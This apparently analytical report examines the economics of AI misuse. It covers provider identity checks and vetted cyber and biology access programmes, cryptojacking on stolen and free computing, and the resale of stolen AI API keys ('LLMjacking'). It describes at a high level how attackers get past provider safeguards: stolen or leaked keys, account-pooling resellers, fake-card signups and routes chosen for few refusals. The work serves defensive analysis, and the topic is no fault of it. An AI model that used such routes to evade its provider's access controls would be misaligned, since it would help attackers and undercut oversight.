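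Cyberattacks are different, because open-weight models still lag by six to seven months. An attacker who needs a model to carry out the later steps of an attack like the one in AISI's simulated company network has no open substitute yet, so a ban could in principle deprive them of the attack's full value.

Whether bans deter such an attacker depends on the attacker's profit margin. Xiao and colleagues' smart-contract agent needed about 1,425 runs for each flaw and made a profit of $109 per flaw. If every run carried a 1% chance of a ban that cost the attacker $6.84, bans would take $97 of that profit on average. The same $97 would make little difference to an extortionist hoping for a $2 million ransom.

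### Checks that money alone can't pass

Against attackers with that much at stake, a provider needs a safeguard that they can't weaken by spending more, and identity checks are an attempt at one. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for proof of identity for certain capabilities and during some routine checks. Users must show an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and the process usually takes less than five minutes. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* adds that a policy from July 2026 lets Anthropic offer this check to some flagged accounts instead of banning them immediately.

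Such a check changes what *R* measures. An honest user spends five minutes on it once, but a banned user who wants to return needs somebody else's identity, and can't get one just by working for another half hour. The companies don't publish how often people pass with a false or borrowed identity, so the price of returning is hard to estimate.

For the most dangerous capabilities, providers also decide who gets access. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of defenders. Of the two, the public could buy only Fable. The current version of Mythos is also restricted to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI says that a purchase or commercial agreement does not by itself guarantee access to its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak.

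The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, and Daybreak has two. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* accepts only organisations, and Google checks their security history and ethical record.

| Programme | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or business verification and a description of the security work |
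| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of established security testing, staff background checks and no more than 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical infrastructure | A review in collaboration with the US government and no more than 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or organisational verification; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key |
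| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Separate approval, with a further approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |
| Google, Fairwind | Organisations | Background checks, access for internal security teams only and no resale |

Approval reduces the number of refusals but doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic still forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data at every level, and it requires most participants to accept data retention so that it can monitor them. OpenAI still applies standard safeguards to its newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, for Daybreak Blue users.

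Access for biology research works in a similar way. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and compensate OpenAI if someone else sues over use that breaks the terms. OpenAI also has a specialised model for this field, which eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply for since September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

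These conditions would make a false application slow as well as expensive. A small security-testing firm that applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and evidence of recent work. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, then by the time a sham firm was old enough to apply, anyone could probably download a model as good as the one its founders had wanted. The founders would then be applying for newer closed models, after paying a year's costs with no assurance of approval.

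A thief might prefer to steal access from an organisation that has already qualified, and there are many of them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* mentions 2,000 approved organisations, and Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counts more than 650 partners in Google's programme. Anthropic makes participants replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even at the lowest level. These rules reduce *T* for a stolen key, just as a quick ban does for a fake account.

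### The cost to everyone else

These measures deter misuse efficiently only if they burden legitimate users less than attackers, and often they don't. A fraudster with a stolen card can pass a payment check that an honest student without a card fails. On OpenRouter's free plan, a single $10 deposit raises the cap from 50 requests a day to 1,000, even if the user never spends the money on models. This is a good deal for anyone who can pay online, but it keeps students who can't at the lower cap.

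Security students have a harder time getting access. Anthropic excludes its free plan from the Cyber Verification Program and doesn't accept student cards as identification. OpenAI requires individuals who want Daybreak Blue to be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check, and register a physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't qualify. People learning security testing outside a company can't apply for the higher levels of either programme.

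Access also depends on where people live. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI can't approve anyone there, whatever their qualifications. Anthropic may ban accounts created in unsupported locations. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that the identity check for OpenAI's newest developer models would require photo ID from a permitted country. A well-funded criminal group can probably find a member or a company in a permitted country more easily than a doctoral student can move to one.

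In biology, access depends partly on a researcher's institution. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and offers to reduce it for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, complains that academics outside the major research centres, including those in Brazil, get blanket refusals for ordinary biomedical work. This is one person's account and doesn't show how common the problem is, but the eligibility rules would lead one to expect it.

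Students may get access through a supervisor. Under Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution can register for a team plan and add the members of the laboratory, but an independent researcher has nobody to add them.

These controls can also block legitimate use by mistake. OpenAI removed some people from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work.

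Small error rates add up for heavy users, just as they do for attackers. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one legitimate output in 10,000 and correctly flags one malicious output in 100. Although it is 100 times as likely to flag a malicious output as a legitimate one, a developer who generates 10,000 legitimate outputs in a year would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm led to a ban, the provider would lose most of its busiest customers. If it led to a five-minute identity check, most of them would put up with it, though a developer without an acceptable ID would still lose the account.

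A provider that knows who its customers are can charge the legitimate ones less. A general price rise would stop the defenders of smart contracts before it stopped the thieves, but vetting lets a provider treat the two groups differently, as reputation-based postage would have done for email. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access to Daybreak. At $4,800 for a hundred-agent search, $1 million would pay for about 200 searches. Anthropic offers scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, and any researcher may apply.

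## Mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers

Cryptojacking means mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers or cloud accounts without permission. Anyone who rented the same computers at market prices to mine would lose nearly all their money, but criminals have mined this way since about 2011 because somebody else pays for the computing. Companies that give away computing have fought cryptojacking with card checks and usage caps, much as AI companies now fight misuse.

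### Why mining on rented computers loses money

A cryptocurrency has no bank to keep its records. Instead, computers compete to add each new batch of transactions, and the winner receives new coins. To win, a computer has to solve a puzzle much like the one in hashcash, which takes many tries. Most miners join a pool, which divides its winnings according to how much work each member did. Leaving out the pool's fee, a miner's average daily income is

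(*m* ÷ *M*) × *N* × *v*

where *m* is the number of tries per second that the miner's computers make, *M* is the number that everyone's computers make, *N* is the number of coins released each day and *v* is the price of a coin.

Bitcoin miners use chips built only for mining, which have raised *M* so far that an ordinary computer earns almost nothing. Criminals therefore prefer Monero, a currency released in 2014. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) explains that Monero's puzzle needs a lot of memory, which takes away most of the advantage of specialised chips. Monero payments are also hard to trace.

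Even mining Monero loses money on rented servers. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) reports tests by Sysdig, a cloud-security company, on many configurations of Amazon's servers. Mining one coin typically cost about $11,000 in rent, when a coin was worth about $200. A renter would have broken even only if the rent had fallen by 98%.

### What the thief gains and the victim loses

Sysdig ran these tests while investigating TeamTNT, a group, or possibly one person, that broke into cloud servers. It traced about 40 coins, worth $8,100, to TeamTNT and estimated that mining them had added $430,000 to the victims' cloud bills. From these figures, Sysdig (2022) reported that victims lost $53 for every dollar the thief gained.

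The table compares TeamTNT with someone who rented the same servers. It leaves out labour and assumes that the number of other miners stays the same.

| Case | Value of coins | Cloud bill | Renter's result | Thief's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's estimate | $8,100 | $430,000 | −$421,900 | +$8,100 |
| Cloud prices double | $8,100 | $860,000 | −$851,900 | +$8,100 |
| Monero's price doubles | $16,200 | $430,000 | −$413,800 | +$16,200 |

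Doubling the price of cloud computing would cost the victims another $430,000 and leave the thief's income unchanged. Despite the waste, mining on stolen computing is worthwhile for the thief as long as the money and effort they put in are worth less than 1.9 cents for each dollar of list price.

The other expenses are low. A pool pays the coins out directly, so delivery costs almost nothing. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found ready-made mining malware on sale for an average of $35, and some sellers gave it away for 2% of the proceeds. Lang notes that mining also attracts less police attention than ransomware. The thief's main problem is that each computer earns little. TeamTNT reportedly broke into more than 10,000 systems in one campaign. If all the coins that Sysdig traced had come from those systems, each would have earned 81 cents. Mining this way is profitable only if breaking into one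 more computer costs almost nothing, as it did for the spammers who used hijacked machines.

The 53-to-1 ratio is an estimate from experiments rather than a total of victims' actual bills. It depends on Monero's price in April 2022, and would have been about 27 to 1 if the price had been twice as high. It also doesn't apply to victims who own their computers, because they pay for electricity and put up with a slower machine instead of paying rent.

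Cloud companies sometimes cover their customers' losses from unauthorised mining. Weiss (2023), in *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*, reports that Google promised to refund these losses to customers who enrolled in its premium security service. A refund doesn't reduce the thief's income, but it gives Google a stronger reason to detect mining early.

### How much criminals have earned

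Mining pools often publish how much they have paid to each account, so researchers can measure this crime unusually well. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil collected about a million malicious mining programs, extracted the account details from them and looked up the payments. They grouped programs that shared accounts or infrastructure into campaigns. By April 2019, 2,235 campaigns had earned 741,000 Monero coins, about 4.4% of those in circulation. The coins were worth $58 million, mostly valued at the exchange rate on the day of payment. That is just over $1 million a month for four and a half years.

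Ten campaigns earned 60% of the coins, and the largest made about $20 million. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's breakdown shows that 2,013 of 2,235 campaigns, or 90%, earned fewer than 100 coins, although they write that 99% did. A hundred coins were worth $5,400 at the average rate they used when payment dates were missing.

The total is probably too low, because some pools don't publish payments. Palo Alto Networks had earlier estimated $175 million, three times as much (Bisson, 2018). But it put the criminals' share of all Monero at 5%, so the two studies' coin counts are close, and their totals differ mainly because they valued the coins differently. Several of the largest campaigns mined many of their coins when Monero cost only a dollar or two. If the criminals had kept all 741,000 coins until April 2022, the coins would have been worth about $150 million.

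Monero's developers unintentionally made cryptojacking much harder when they changed the currency's mining puzzle in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019 to make specialised chips useless. An honest miner only had to install an update, but a cryptojacker had to update every infected computer, or pay again if they had paid someone else to infect them. Only 28% of campaigns were active after the first change, 11% after the second and 3.5% after the third. Some would have ended anyway because Monero's price was falling, and the data stop too soon after the third change to include criminals who were slow to update. Still, the changes burdened criminals far more than honest miners, which a general price rise can't do.

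### Mining in web browsers

In 2017 the company Coinhive began offering website owners a script that mined Monero in their visitors' browsers. Coinhive kept 30% of the coins and the website owner got the rest. According to *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking* (Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues, 2018), visitors typically didn't know about the mining or agree to it. Criminals also planted the script on other people's websites. *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich* (Bijmans, Booij and Doerr, 2019) examined 49 million randomly sampled web domains and found mining on about 5,400 of them, or 0.011%.

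The income per visitor was tiny. *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) estimates that a site with 87 million visits a month, lasting four and a half minutes on average, earned $2,747 a month, or $31 per million visits. A site with less than a fifth as many visits earned slightly more because people stayed for almost 29 minutes. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil consider such estimates unreliable because they depend on guesses about visitor numbers, the length of visits and the visitors' devices.

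Website owners paid nothing for their visitors' computing power, but they could also earn money by showing those visitors adverts. Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020), in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, cite research which found that mining earned more than adverts only if a visitor stayed longer than about five and a half minutes. Only two of the ten sites listed in *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* had average visits that long. Free film sites suited mining better, and Varlioglu and colleagues found that cryptojackers favoured them.

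Coinhive closed in March 2019, after Monero had lost as much as 85% of its value in a year. It told users the service "isn't economically viable anymore". Later that year, Varlioglu and colleagues checked 2,770 websites that had mined in visitors' browsers before the closure and found that only 24 still did. They then searched for the scripts those 24 sites used and found 632 sites that were still mining.

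Falling income was only part of the reason sites stopped mining. Varlioglu and colleagues examined 500 of the old sites by hand and found that 58 still contained Coinhive's script and were trying to connect to a service that no longer existed. These sites had stopped because Coinhive had closed and nobody had replaced it.

Other kinds of cryptojacking continued. Malwarebytes' *Cryptojacking in the post-Coinhive era* (2019) reports that criminals had already turned to hacked internet routers in 2018, which let them mine on every connected device, whatever website the user visited. That method had also declined by May 2019. But SonicWall's *Cryptojacking in 2019* (2019) counted 52.7 million cryptojacking attacks in the first half of 2019, and Coinhive was closed for most of that period.

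### Free trials and free build servers

Many software developers use online services that build and test a program each time its code changes. These services have to run whatever code a customer sends, and many had free plans. LayerCI, one of the providers, describes a user who changed the same small project every hour, 717 times in a month, to run a miner on five such services.

The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* lists ten companies affected in 2021. Some gangs had switched from hijacking servers to using free plans. An engineer at one provider said that miners sometimes bought its cheaper accounts too, because these cost far less than renting from Amazon, and ran them at full capacity. A low flat fee can attract the same abuse as a free plan if usage is unlimited.

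Docker (2021) closed about 10,000 mining accounts by the end of April, and around 2,200 more miners appeared the following week. In June it ended seven years of free access to its build service. Microsoft, Sourcehut and TravisCI also withdrew free offers or announced that they would, so honest developers lost free computing along with the miners.

To try to keep its free plan, GitLab began requiring new free users in May 2021 to provide a valid payment card before they could use their 400 free minutes (GitLab, 2021). It checked the card but didn't charge it. GitLab expected this to make abuse "more difficult and expensive" but not to end it. In July it added a quota of 50,000 minutes for new users' public projects.

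The card check worked for a while, but by September mining was increasing again because some miners were using one card to verify many accounts, according to GitLab's staff proposal *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*. GitLab had not stored enough information to tell which accounts shared a card, so its staff proposed recording the last four digits and the card type. If passing the check costs an attacker $10, using the same card for a hundred accounts reduces the cost to ten cents per account.

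An operation that researchers named PurpleUrchin shows how little money a miner will accept. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, estimates that earning $137 would use about $103,000 of GitHub's computing, or about $750 for each dollar earned. At that rate, a free account, which used $15 of computing a month, earned about two cents a month. The actual earnings may have been lower, because the $137 appears to be the value of one Monero coin, and PurpleUrchin was mining less valuable currencies.

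If an account earned two cents a month, a 26-cent phone verification would cost more than a year's earnings. Nobody would open accounts by hand for that return, so software had to do it. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reports more than 130,000 accounts on several services. If each had earned two cents a month, together they would have brought in about $2,600 a month. Unit 42 also found unpaid bills, one of them for $190, on accounts that the group had probably opened with fake or stolen cards.

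Smaller allowances make this harder. At PurpleUrchin's estimated earnings per minute, a miner would earn 0.4 cents from GitLab's 400 free minutes, compared with 50 cents from the 50,000-minute quota. With the smaller allowance, a miner would need 125 times as many accounts to earn the same income.

Providers reduced abuse on their own services, but much of it seems to have moved to other providers. In 2022, Trend Micro's *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines* identified more than a thousand code repositories that used GitHub's free servers for mining. That August, Heroku, where PurpleUrchin had over 100,000 accounts, announced the end of its free plans and blamed the "extraordinary" effort of managing fraud and abuse. In November, PurpleUrchin was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute, far more than in the previous two months.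 The timing suggests that it was replacing its Heroku accounts, though Unit 42 doesn't establish that. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) described miners who used free online courses to access Google's AI platform. No one has measured the total across all providers, so it isn't clear how much the checks reduced free-trial mining overall.

### Whether attacks follow coin prices

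If thieves respond to what they earn, mining should increase when coins are worth more. In 2021 Biasini, of the security company Cisco Talos, found that detected mining and Monero's price had moved almost identically, except during a short price drop early that year. Mining peaked when Monero reached its highest price ever. This surprised Biasini, because setting up a mining operation supposedly takes a long time. But criminals who already control computers can probably start mining on them quickly.

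SonicWall's attack counts at first followed Bitcoin's price, falling with it in late 2018 and rising with it from February 2019 (The Next Web, 2019). But the counts reached more than 100 million in 2022, the highest until then, and 1.1 billion in 2023, even though Bitcoin was well below its November 2021 price of $68,000. Bitcoin's price fell to just above $16,000 in 2022 and had recovered only to about $30,000 when DL News reported on the surge in 2023.

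SonicWall's researchers suggested that the lower price had contributed to the rise in attacks, because honest miners could no longer cover their costs. When honest miners switch off their machines, *M* in the income formula falls and everyone else gets a larger share of the coins. That could partly offset a price drop, but *M* would have to fall by three quarters to cancel a drop that large. This effect can't plausibly explain a more than sevenfold rise in attacks in one year. SonicWall counts attempted attacks on its own customers, so one very active campaign could raise the total enormously without earning much.

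Coin prices therefore help explain when mining rises and falls, but the cost of obtaining computers also matters. The victims' losses don't seem to matter. PurpleUrchin could open GitHub accounts so cheaply that it kept mining there, even though it earned only about a fourteenth as much per dollar of stolen computing as TeamTNT did on Amazon's servers.

Thieves also change what they mine and where. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil cite a study from 2014 that traced at least 4,500 bitcoins, then worth $3.2 million, to malware. When they looked up Bitcoin accounts themselves a few years later, they found less than $5,000. Cimpanu (2026), in *BGP attack hijacks Bitcoin mining*, reports a different method used in November 2026, in which attackers diverted the work of specialised Bitcoin mining machines to their own servers and collected the rewards.

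Ordinary cryptojacking is still common. CNews' *На криптоджекинг пришлось 63% активности вредоносных семейств* (2026), a Russian report based on data from the security company Informzashchita, attributes 63% of malware families' activity to it. The newest targets include computers that run AI. Markovic's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes a network of hijacked servers, most of which were running AI tools. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports mining on servers with graphics chips.

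### Where the comparison with AI fails

Some criminals who gain access to AI systems still mine cryptocurrency. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes attackers who broke into a gateway, a server that passes requests to AI models, and used their access for mining. Criminals may choose mining because they can sell a coin at a published price without knowing anything about the buyer, while a model's output is worth something only to a person who has a use for it.

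A miner can also use any amount of stolen computing, but most people who misuse AI can use only a limited amount. Claude Haiku 5.5 could write more than two billion phishing emails for $430,000, the value of the server time that TeamTNT used. Delivering them would cost about $170,000 at the retail price from the Storm study, and the fraudster would also need two billion addresses. Free inference doesn't provide the delivery or the addresses. A criminal with more stolen access than they can use has to find a buyer for the rest or leave it unused.

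Catching the thief early works much better against mining than against the theft of AI inference. If a cloud company shuts down a hijacked server after $100 of use, the miner has earned about $1.90. The same $100 buys two long agent sessions with Claude Fable 5.2, and a single session might find a valuable software flaw. A usage limit low enough to make mining not worth the effort could still leave an attacker enough inference for one serious attack.

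Mining on rented servers returns about two cents per dollar, so it depends almost entirely on theft, but some misuse of AI is profitable even at list prices. Xiao and colleagues' smart-contract agent found flaws worth $1.06 for every dollar spent on inference. Stealing the inference would raise its profit per flaw from $109 to $1,847, before other costs. It would also make much less lucrative searches worthwhile. A thief who accepted as low a return as TeamTNT did would keep searching even if the average flaw brought in only $33, unless the stolen access could be sold for more.

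## The market in stolen AI access

A thief who mines cryptocurrency on a stolen cloud account earns about two cents for each dollar added to the victim's bill. Selling AI access from the same account can bring in far more, and criminals have built a market for it. Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for using or reselling someone else's paid access to language models without permission. The resale price matters for misuse because it is what a thief gives up by using stolen access instead of selling it.

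### What the victims pay

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described the first case Sysdig found. The attackers had stolen cloud credentials and were checking which of ten AI services they could reach, without running any real queries at that stage. Sysdig also found signs of software that lets many people share a pool of accounts, which suggested the attackers planned to sell access.

The often-quoted cost of this attack, $46,000 a day, is a calculated maximum for a model that is now old. Brucato took the average of Claude 2's input and output prices, $16 per million tokens, and Amazon's starting limit of 500,000 tokens a minute. An attacker who used the whole limit in four of Amazon's regions, day and night, would cost the victim

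0.5 million tokens × $16 per million × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

At November 2026 prices, the same traffic would cost $69,120 a day with Claude Fable 5.2 and $864 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, but that figure was also a calculation.

By 2026, some victims were actually facing bills that large. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, its incident-response business. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes its findings of charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several cases the attackers switched on an AI service the victim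 had never used.

Two other victims have described their losses publicly. One is a team of three developers in Mexico (Maruccia, *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*). The other is METR, a research organisation that tests AI models (METR, 2026).

| Case | Charges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers in Mexico, February 2026 | $82,000 | 2 days | $41,000 |
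| METR, March 2026 | About $600,000 | 3 weeks | $29,000 |
| Worst days in Google's cases | Over $100,000 | 1 day | Over $100,000 |
| Victim of one reseller in Google's cases | Almost $1 million | Unclear | Unknown |

The reseller in the last row made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. News reports often pair that figure with the $1 million in charges, but the charges may have built up over a longer time. If those calls alone cost $1 million, each cost almost $2, enough for 250,000 input tokens with Fable 5.2. An agent in the middle of a long session can send that much in one call, unlike an ordinary chat.

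None of these figures is an average. Duggan (2026) points out in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* that Google gives neither the number of victims nor their total losses, and presumably it chose striking cases. Unit 42 reports charges of nearly $1 million but also gives no overall total.

A victim's loss can also differ from the bill. METR lost no money, because an AI developer had given it the credits for free. The Mexican developers asked Google for relief and say it hasn't offered any. Unit 42 warns that victims generally have little chance of getting their money back and that the cost could bankrupt a small business.

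### What the resellers charge

Muncaster reports that, according to Google, some criminals steal access and others sell it. Google calls the sellers "LLM Mixers". They combine many stolen accounts behind one service, so a customer doesn't notice when one account stops working and another replaces it.

The reseller that made the 500,000 calls advertised unlimited use for about $60 a month. Duggan compares this with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate plan, so the discount is 40% to 76%. In January 2026, Pillar Security, another security company, documented a reseller offering 40% to 60% off. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports many even cheaper offers on Reddit, with "unlimited premium AI" advertised for around $20 a month.

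A low price doesn't prove that the access is stolen. Unit 42 describes a large grey market, much of it on Chinese-language shopping sites, in which small vendors called transfer stations sell access to the leading models. It reasons that many of them use stolen accounts, because nobody can profit by buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount. But some vendors also send requests to worse models than the customers paid for. A vendor who charges half price for Fable 5.2 gets an average of $8 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. If the vendor secretly uses Haiku 5.5, those tokens cost 20 cents at list price, so the vendor can charge 40 times its cost without stealing anything from an AI company's customers.

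Customers of a real LLMjacker also get less than advertised. The $60 service has posted notices about outages, and Unit 42 warns that vendors may search their customers' conversations for sensitive information, a particular concern for an attacker planning a crime. The discount partly compensates for these risks, so stolen access is a worse deal than its price suggests.

### The bill, the resale price and the profit

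The victim's bill, the resale price and the thieves' profit can differ greatly. Suppose thieves use $100,000 of stolen inference, at list price, and spend $2,000 running the service. The next table shows what they earn if they sell all of it by the token, or if they sell $60 subscriptions to people who each run one $48 agent session a day for 30 days.

| Way of selling | Victim's bill | Customers pay | Profit |
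|---|---|---|---|
| By the token, 40% off | $100,000 | $60,000 | $58,000 |
| By the token, 60% off | $100,000 | $40,000 | $38,000 |
| Unlimited subscriptions | $100,000 | $4,200 | $2,200 |

The profit varies 26-fold even though the victim loses the same amount each time. If one group steals the access and another sells it, they have to share that profit. The real profits are unknown because resellers don't publish accounts. The $1 million charged to one of Google's victims certainly wasn't the reseller's income. A million dollars' worth of tokens sold at 40% off would bring in only $600,000, and this reseller offered a flat fee.

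The table also helps explain why Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking. A reseller who gets 50 cents for a dollar of stolen inference earns about 26 times as much as TeamTNT did by mining with a dollar of stolen computing. Even the subscriptions in the table bring in about four cents per dollar, roughly double what mining did.

### Why stolen access is not free

An attacker who steals an API key pays the AI company nothing, but using the access still has an *opportunity cost* if the attacker could have sold it instead. For example, a thief who could resell a dollar's worth of inference for 50 cents gives up 50 cents by using it, half of what a paying customer would spend.

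Let *p* be the list price per token, *k* the share of that price the thief could keep after the costs of selling, and *q* the chance that the tokens would have found a buyer before the key stopped working. The thief's effective price is

*q* × *k* × *p*

plus whatever it cost to steal the key. If *q* is 1 and *k* is 0.5, Fable 5.2's average price of $16 per million tokens becomes $8. An honest customer pays the same average for Claude Opus 5.5.

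This cost changes which crimes a thief would commit with the key. The smart-contract flaws that Xiao and colleagues' agent found brought in an average of $1,847 each. A thief could resell the inference used per flaw at half price for $869, with much less uncertainty, so searching for flaws is worth only $978 more than selling the access. If the average flaw brought in less than $869, the thief would do better to sell.

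A thief who has stolen access to an expensive model and wants to write phishing emails would usually do better to sell the access and use a cheaper model. A million Fable tokens sold at half price bring in $8, which buys 40 million tokens from Haiku 5.5, and Haiku writes adequate emails. So a thief who calculates carefully will keep the best models for tasks that need them. Many thieves probably don't calculate this carefully, especially if they only want a few emails and have no contacts in the resale market.

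The opportunity cost is much lower when the thief has more access than buyers want. If only a tenth of the tokens would have sold, *q* is 0.1, and the inference for one smart-contract flaw costs the thief $87 in lost sales. The opportunity cost can even be zero at night, if the key would otherwise sit idle while customers sleep. But heavy use might alert the victim. If a reseller earns $1,000 a day from a key and a burst of private use leads the victim to cancel it three days early, the reseller loses $3,000 in income, regardless of how many tokens the burst used.

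Attackers who buy stolen access pay the resale price. For them, a 50% discount has the same effect as halving the list price, and legitimate list prices for any given level of ability halve within months anyway. An unlimited plan is a better deal for heavy users, at least until the service slows down or fails.

Raising list prices might still affect thieves, because a thief who uses stolen access gives up the money from reselling it. If resellers kept offering half price after a tenfold rise, both that forgone money and the buyer's price would rise tenfold. It is far from certain that they would, since their own costs don't depend on the list price and competition might push the discount to 90%. Higher list prices would also make each key more valuable to steal and lead more customers to look for a discount. No one seems to have measured how resale prices respond to list prices.

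### What limits the supply

How much a thief can take from one victim depends on how fast the thief can spend, how long it takes someone to notice, and whether the account has a spending cap:

amount stolen = the smaller of (spending cap) and (spending per day × days until access ends)

A spending cap limits the loss from stolen access even if nobody is monitoring the account. The Mexican developers usually spent $180 a month, so a cap of ten times that would have limited the theft to $1,800, about 2% of what they owed. For METR, a cap of $1,000 a day would have reduced the loss from about $600,000 to $21,000.

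METR's experience shows why sensible organisations go without a spending cap. Its staff routinely run large experiments, so they were accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages. The tokens were free, so nobody had a budget to protect, and at the time METR could not set a limit on that kind of key. A $1,000 cap might also have stopped some of its real work. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, but an alert helps only if someone reads it and acts. Unit 42 notes that thieves who steal an administrator's account instead of a single key may be able to remove the limits and turn off the alerts.

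A company that doesn't use a cloud provider's AI models loses nothing by setting its cap to zero, that is, by blocking them. Duggan lists this among Google's recommendations. A block would have prevented the thefts in which attackers switched on a service the victim had never wanted, provided the attackers couldn't remove it.

A spending cap on a key limits the victim's losses better than it protects the people an attacker targets. An $1,800 cap would make a stolen key nearly worthless to a reseller with hundreds of customers, but it would still cover the cost of finding an average smart-contract flaw.

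Without a spending cap, the victim's loss depends on how quickly someone notices the theft. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The cost of that many requests depends on their length and the model used. If each was the size of a phishing email, they would have cost $40 with Haiku 5.5 and $3,200 with Fable 5.2. At $100,000 a day, a victim who reacts after an hour loses about $4,200, and one who is away for a weekend loses $200,000. Unit 42 has seen resellers add exposed credentials to their services within minutes, so a company that discovers a leak the next morning may already have been losing money for hours.

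Stolen access is hard to detect because it can look like ordinary use. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, suggests that the only obvious signs may be unusual logins and jumps in consumption, which a company can recognise only if it knows what is normal. Microsoft has taken legal action over stolen access to its Azure cloud service. This may discourage the people who run resale businesses, but courts work far too slowly to stop a newly stolen key from being used.

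### How many stolen keys still work

Providers can cancel a key as soon as they learn it has leaked, and they seem to do so often. Fishbein searched files that people had uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, and found 647 different AI keys. Only three still worked, all of them Google Gemini keys that developers had left in Android apps. Fishbein suspects that providers search VirusTotal themselves and automatically cancel any key they find there.

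The sample can't show how long a freshly stolen key lasts, because many of the files were old and providers could see the same website that Fishbein searched. A key taken from a private computer may work until its owner notices, as METR's did for three weeks.

Even a survival rate of 0.5% can leave plenty of keys for thieves. Truffle Security's *Google API keys weren't secrets but then Gemini changed the rules* found 2,863 working Google keys in a huge archive of public web pages from November 2025. Their owners included large financial institutions and security companies. Many website owners had published their keys on purpose, for services such as maps, before the same keys also gave access to Gemini. This count doesn't contradict Fishbein's result, because it doesn't show what share of exposed keys still work. A thief whose software checks keys automatically can profit even if only one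 key in 216 works, as long as that key is worth thousands of dollars.

Break-ins at companies that serve AI developers can add many stolen keys to the market at once. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) listed nine such companies that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and later added three more. They link these attacks to large-scale LLMjacking, but don't say how many keys were stolen. Unit 42 warns that credentials stolen through infected software packages could supply resellers for years. That seems too pessimistic for any single key, since most companies replace their keys after a known theft, but thieves can keep using keys from the few companies that don't.

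### Stolen keys compared with other routes

Fishbein scores five ways attackers get inference without openly paying a provider. Each method can score up to five points on each of five measures, where five is best for the attacker. The totals in the last column weight the measures equally, which Fishbein doesn't do.

| Route | Few refusals | Model ability | Tool support | Amount of use | Low cost | Total |
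|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected servers | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| Anonymous payment through a middleman | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Free plans | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Models sold for crime | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Stolen or leaked keys | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 16 |

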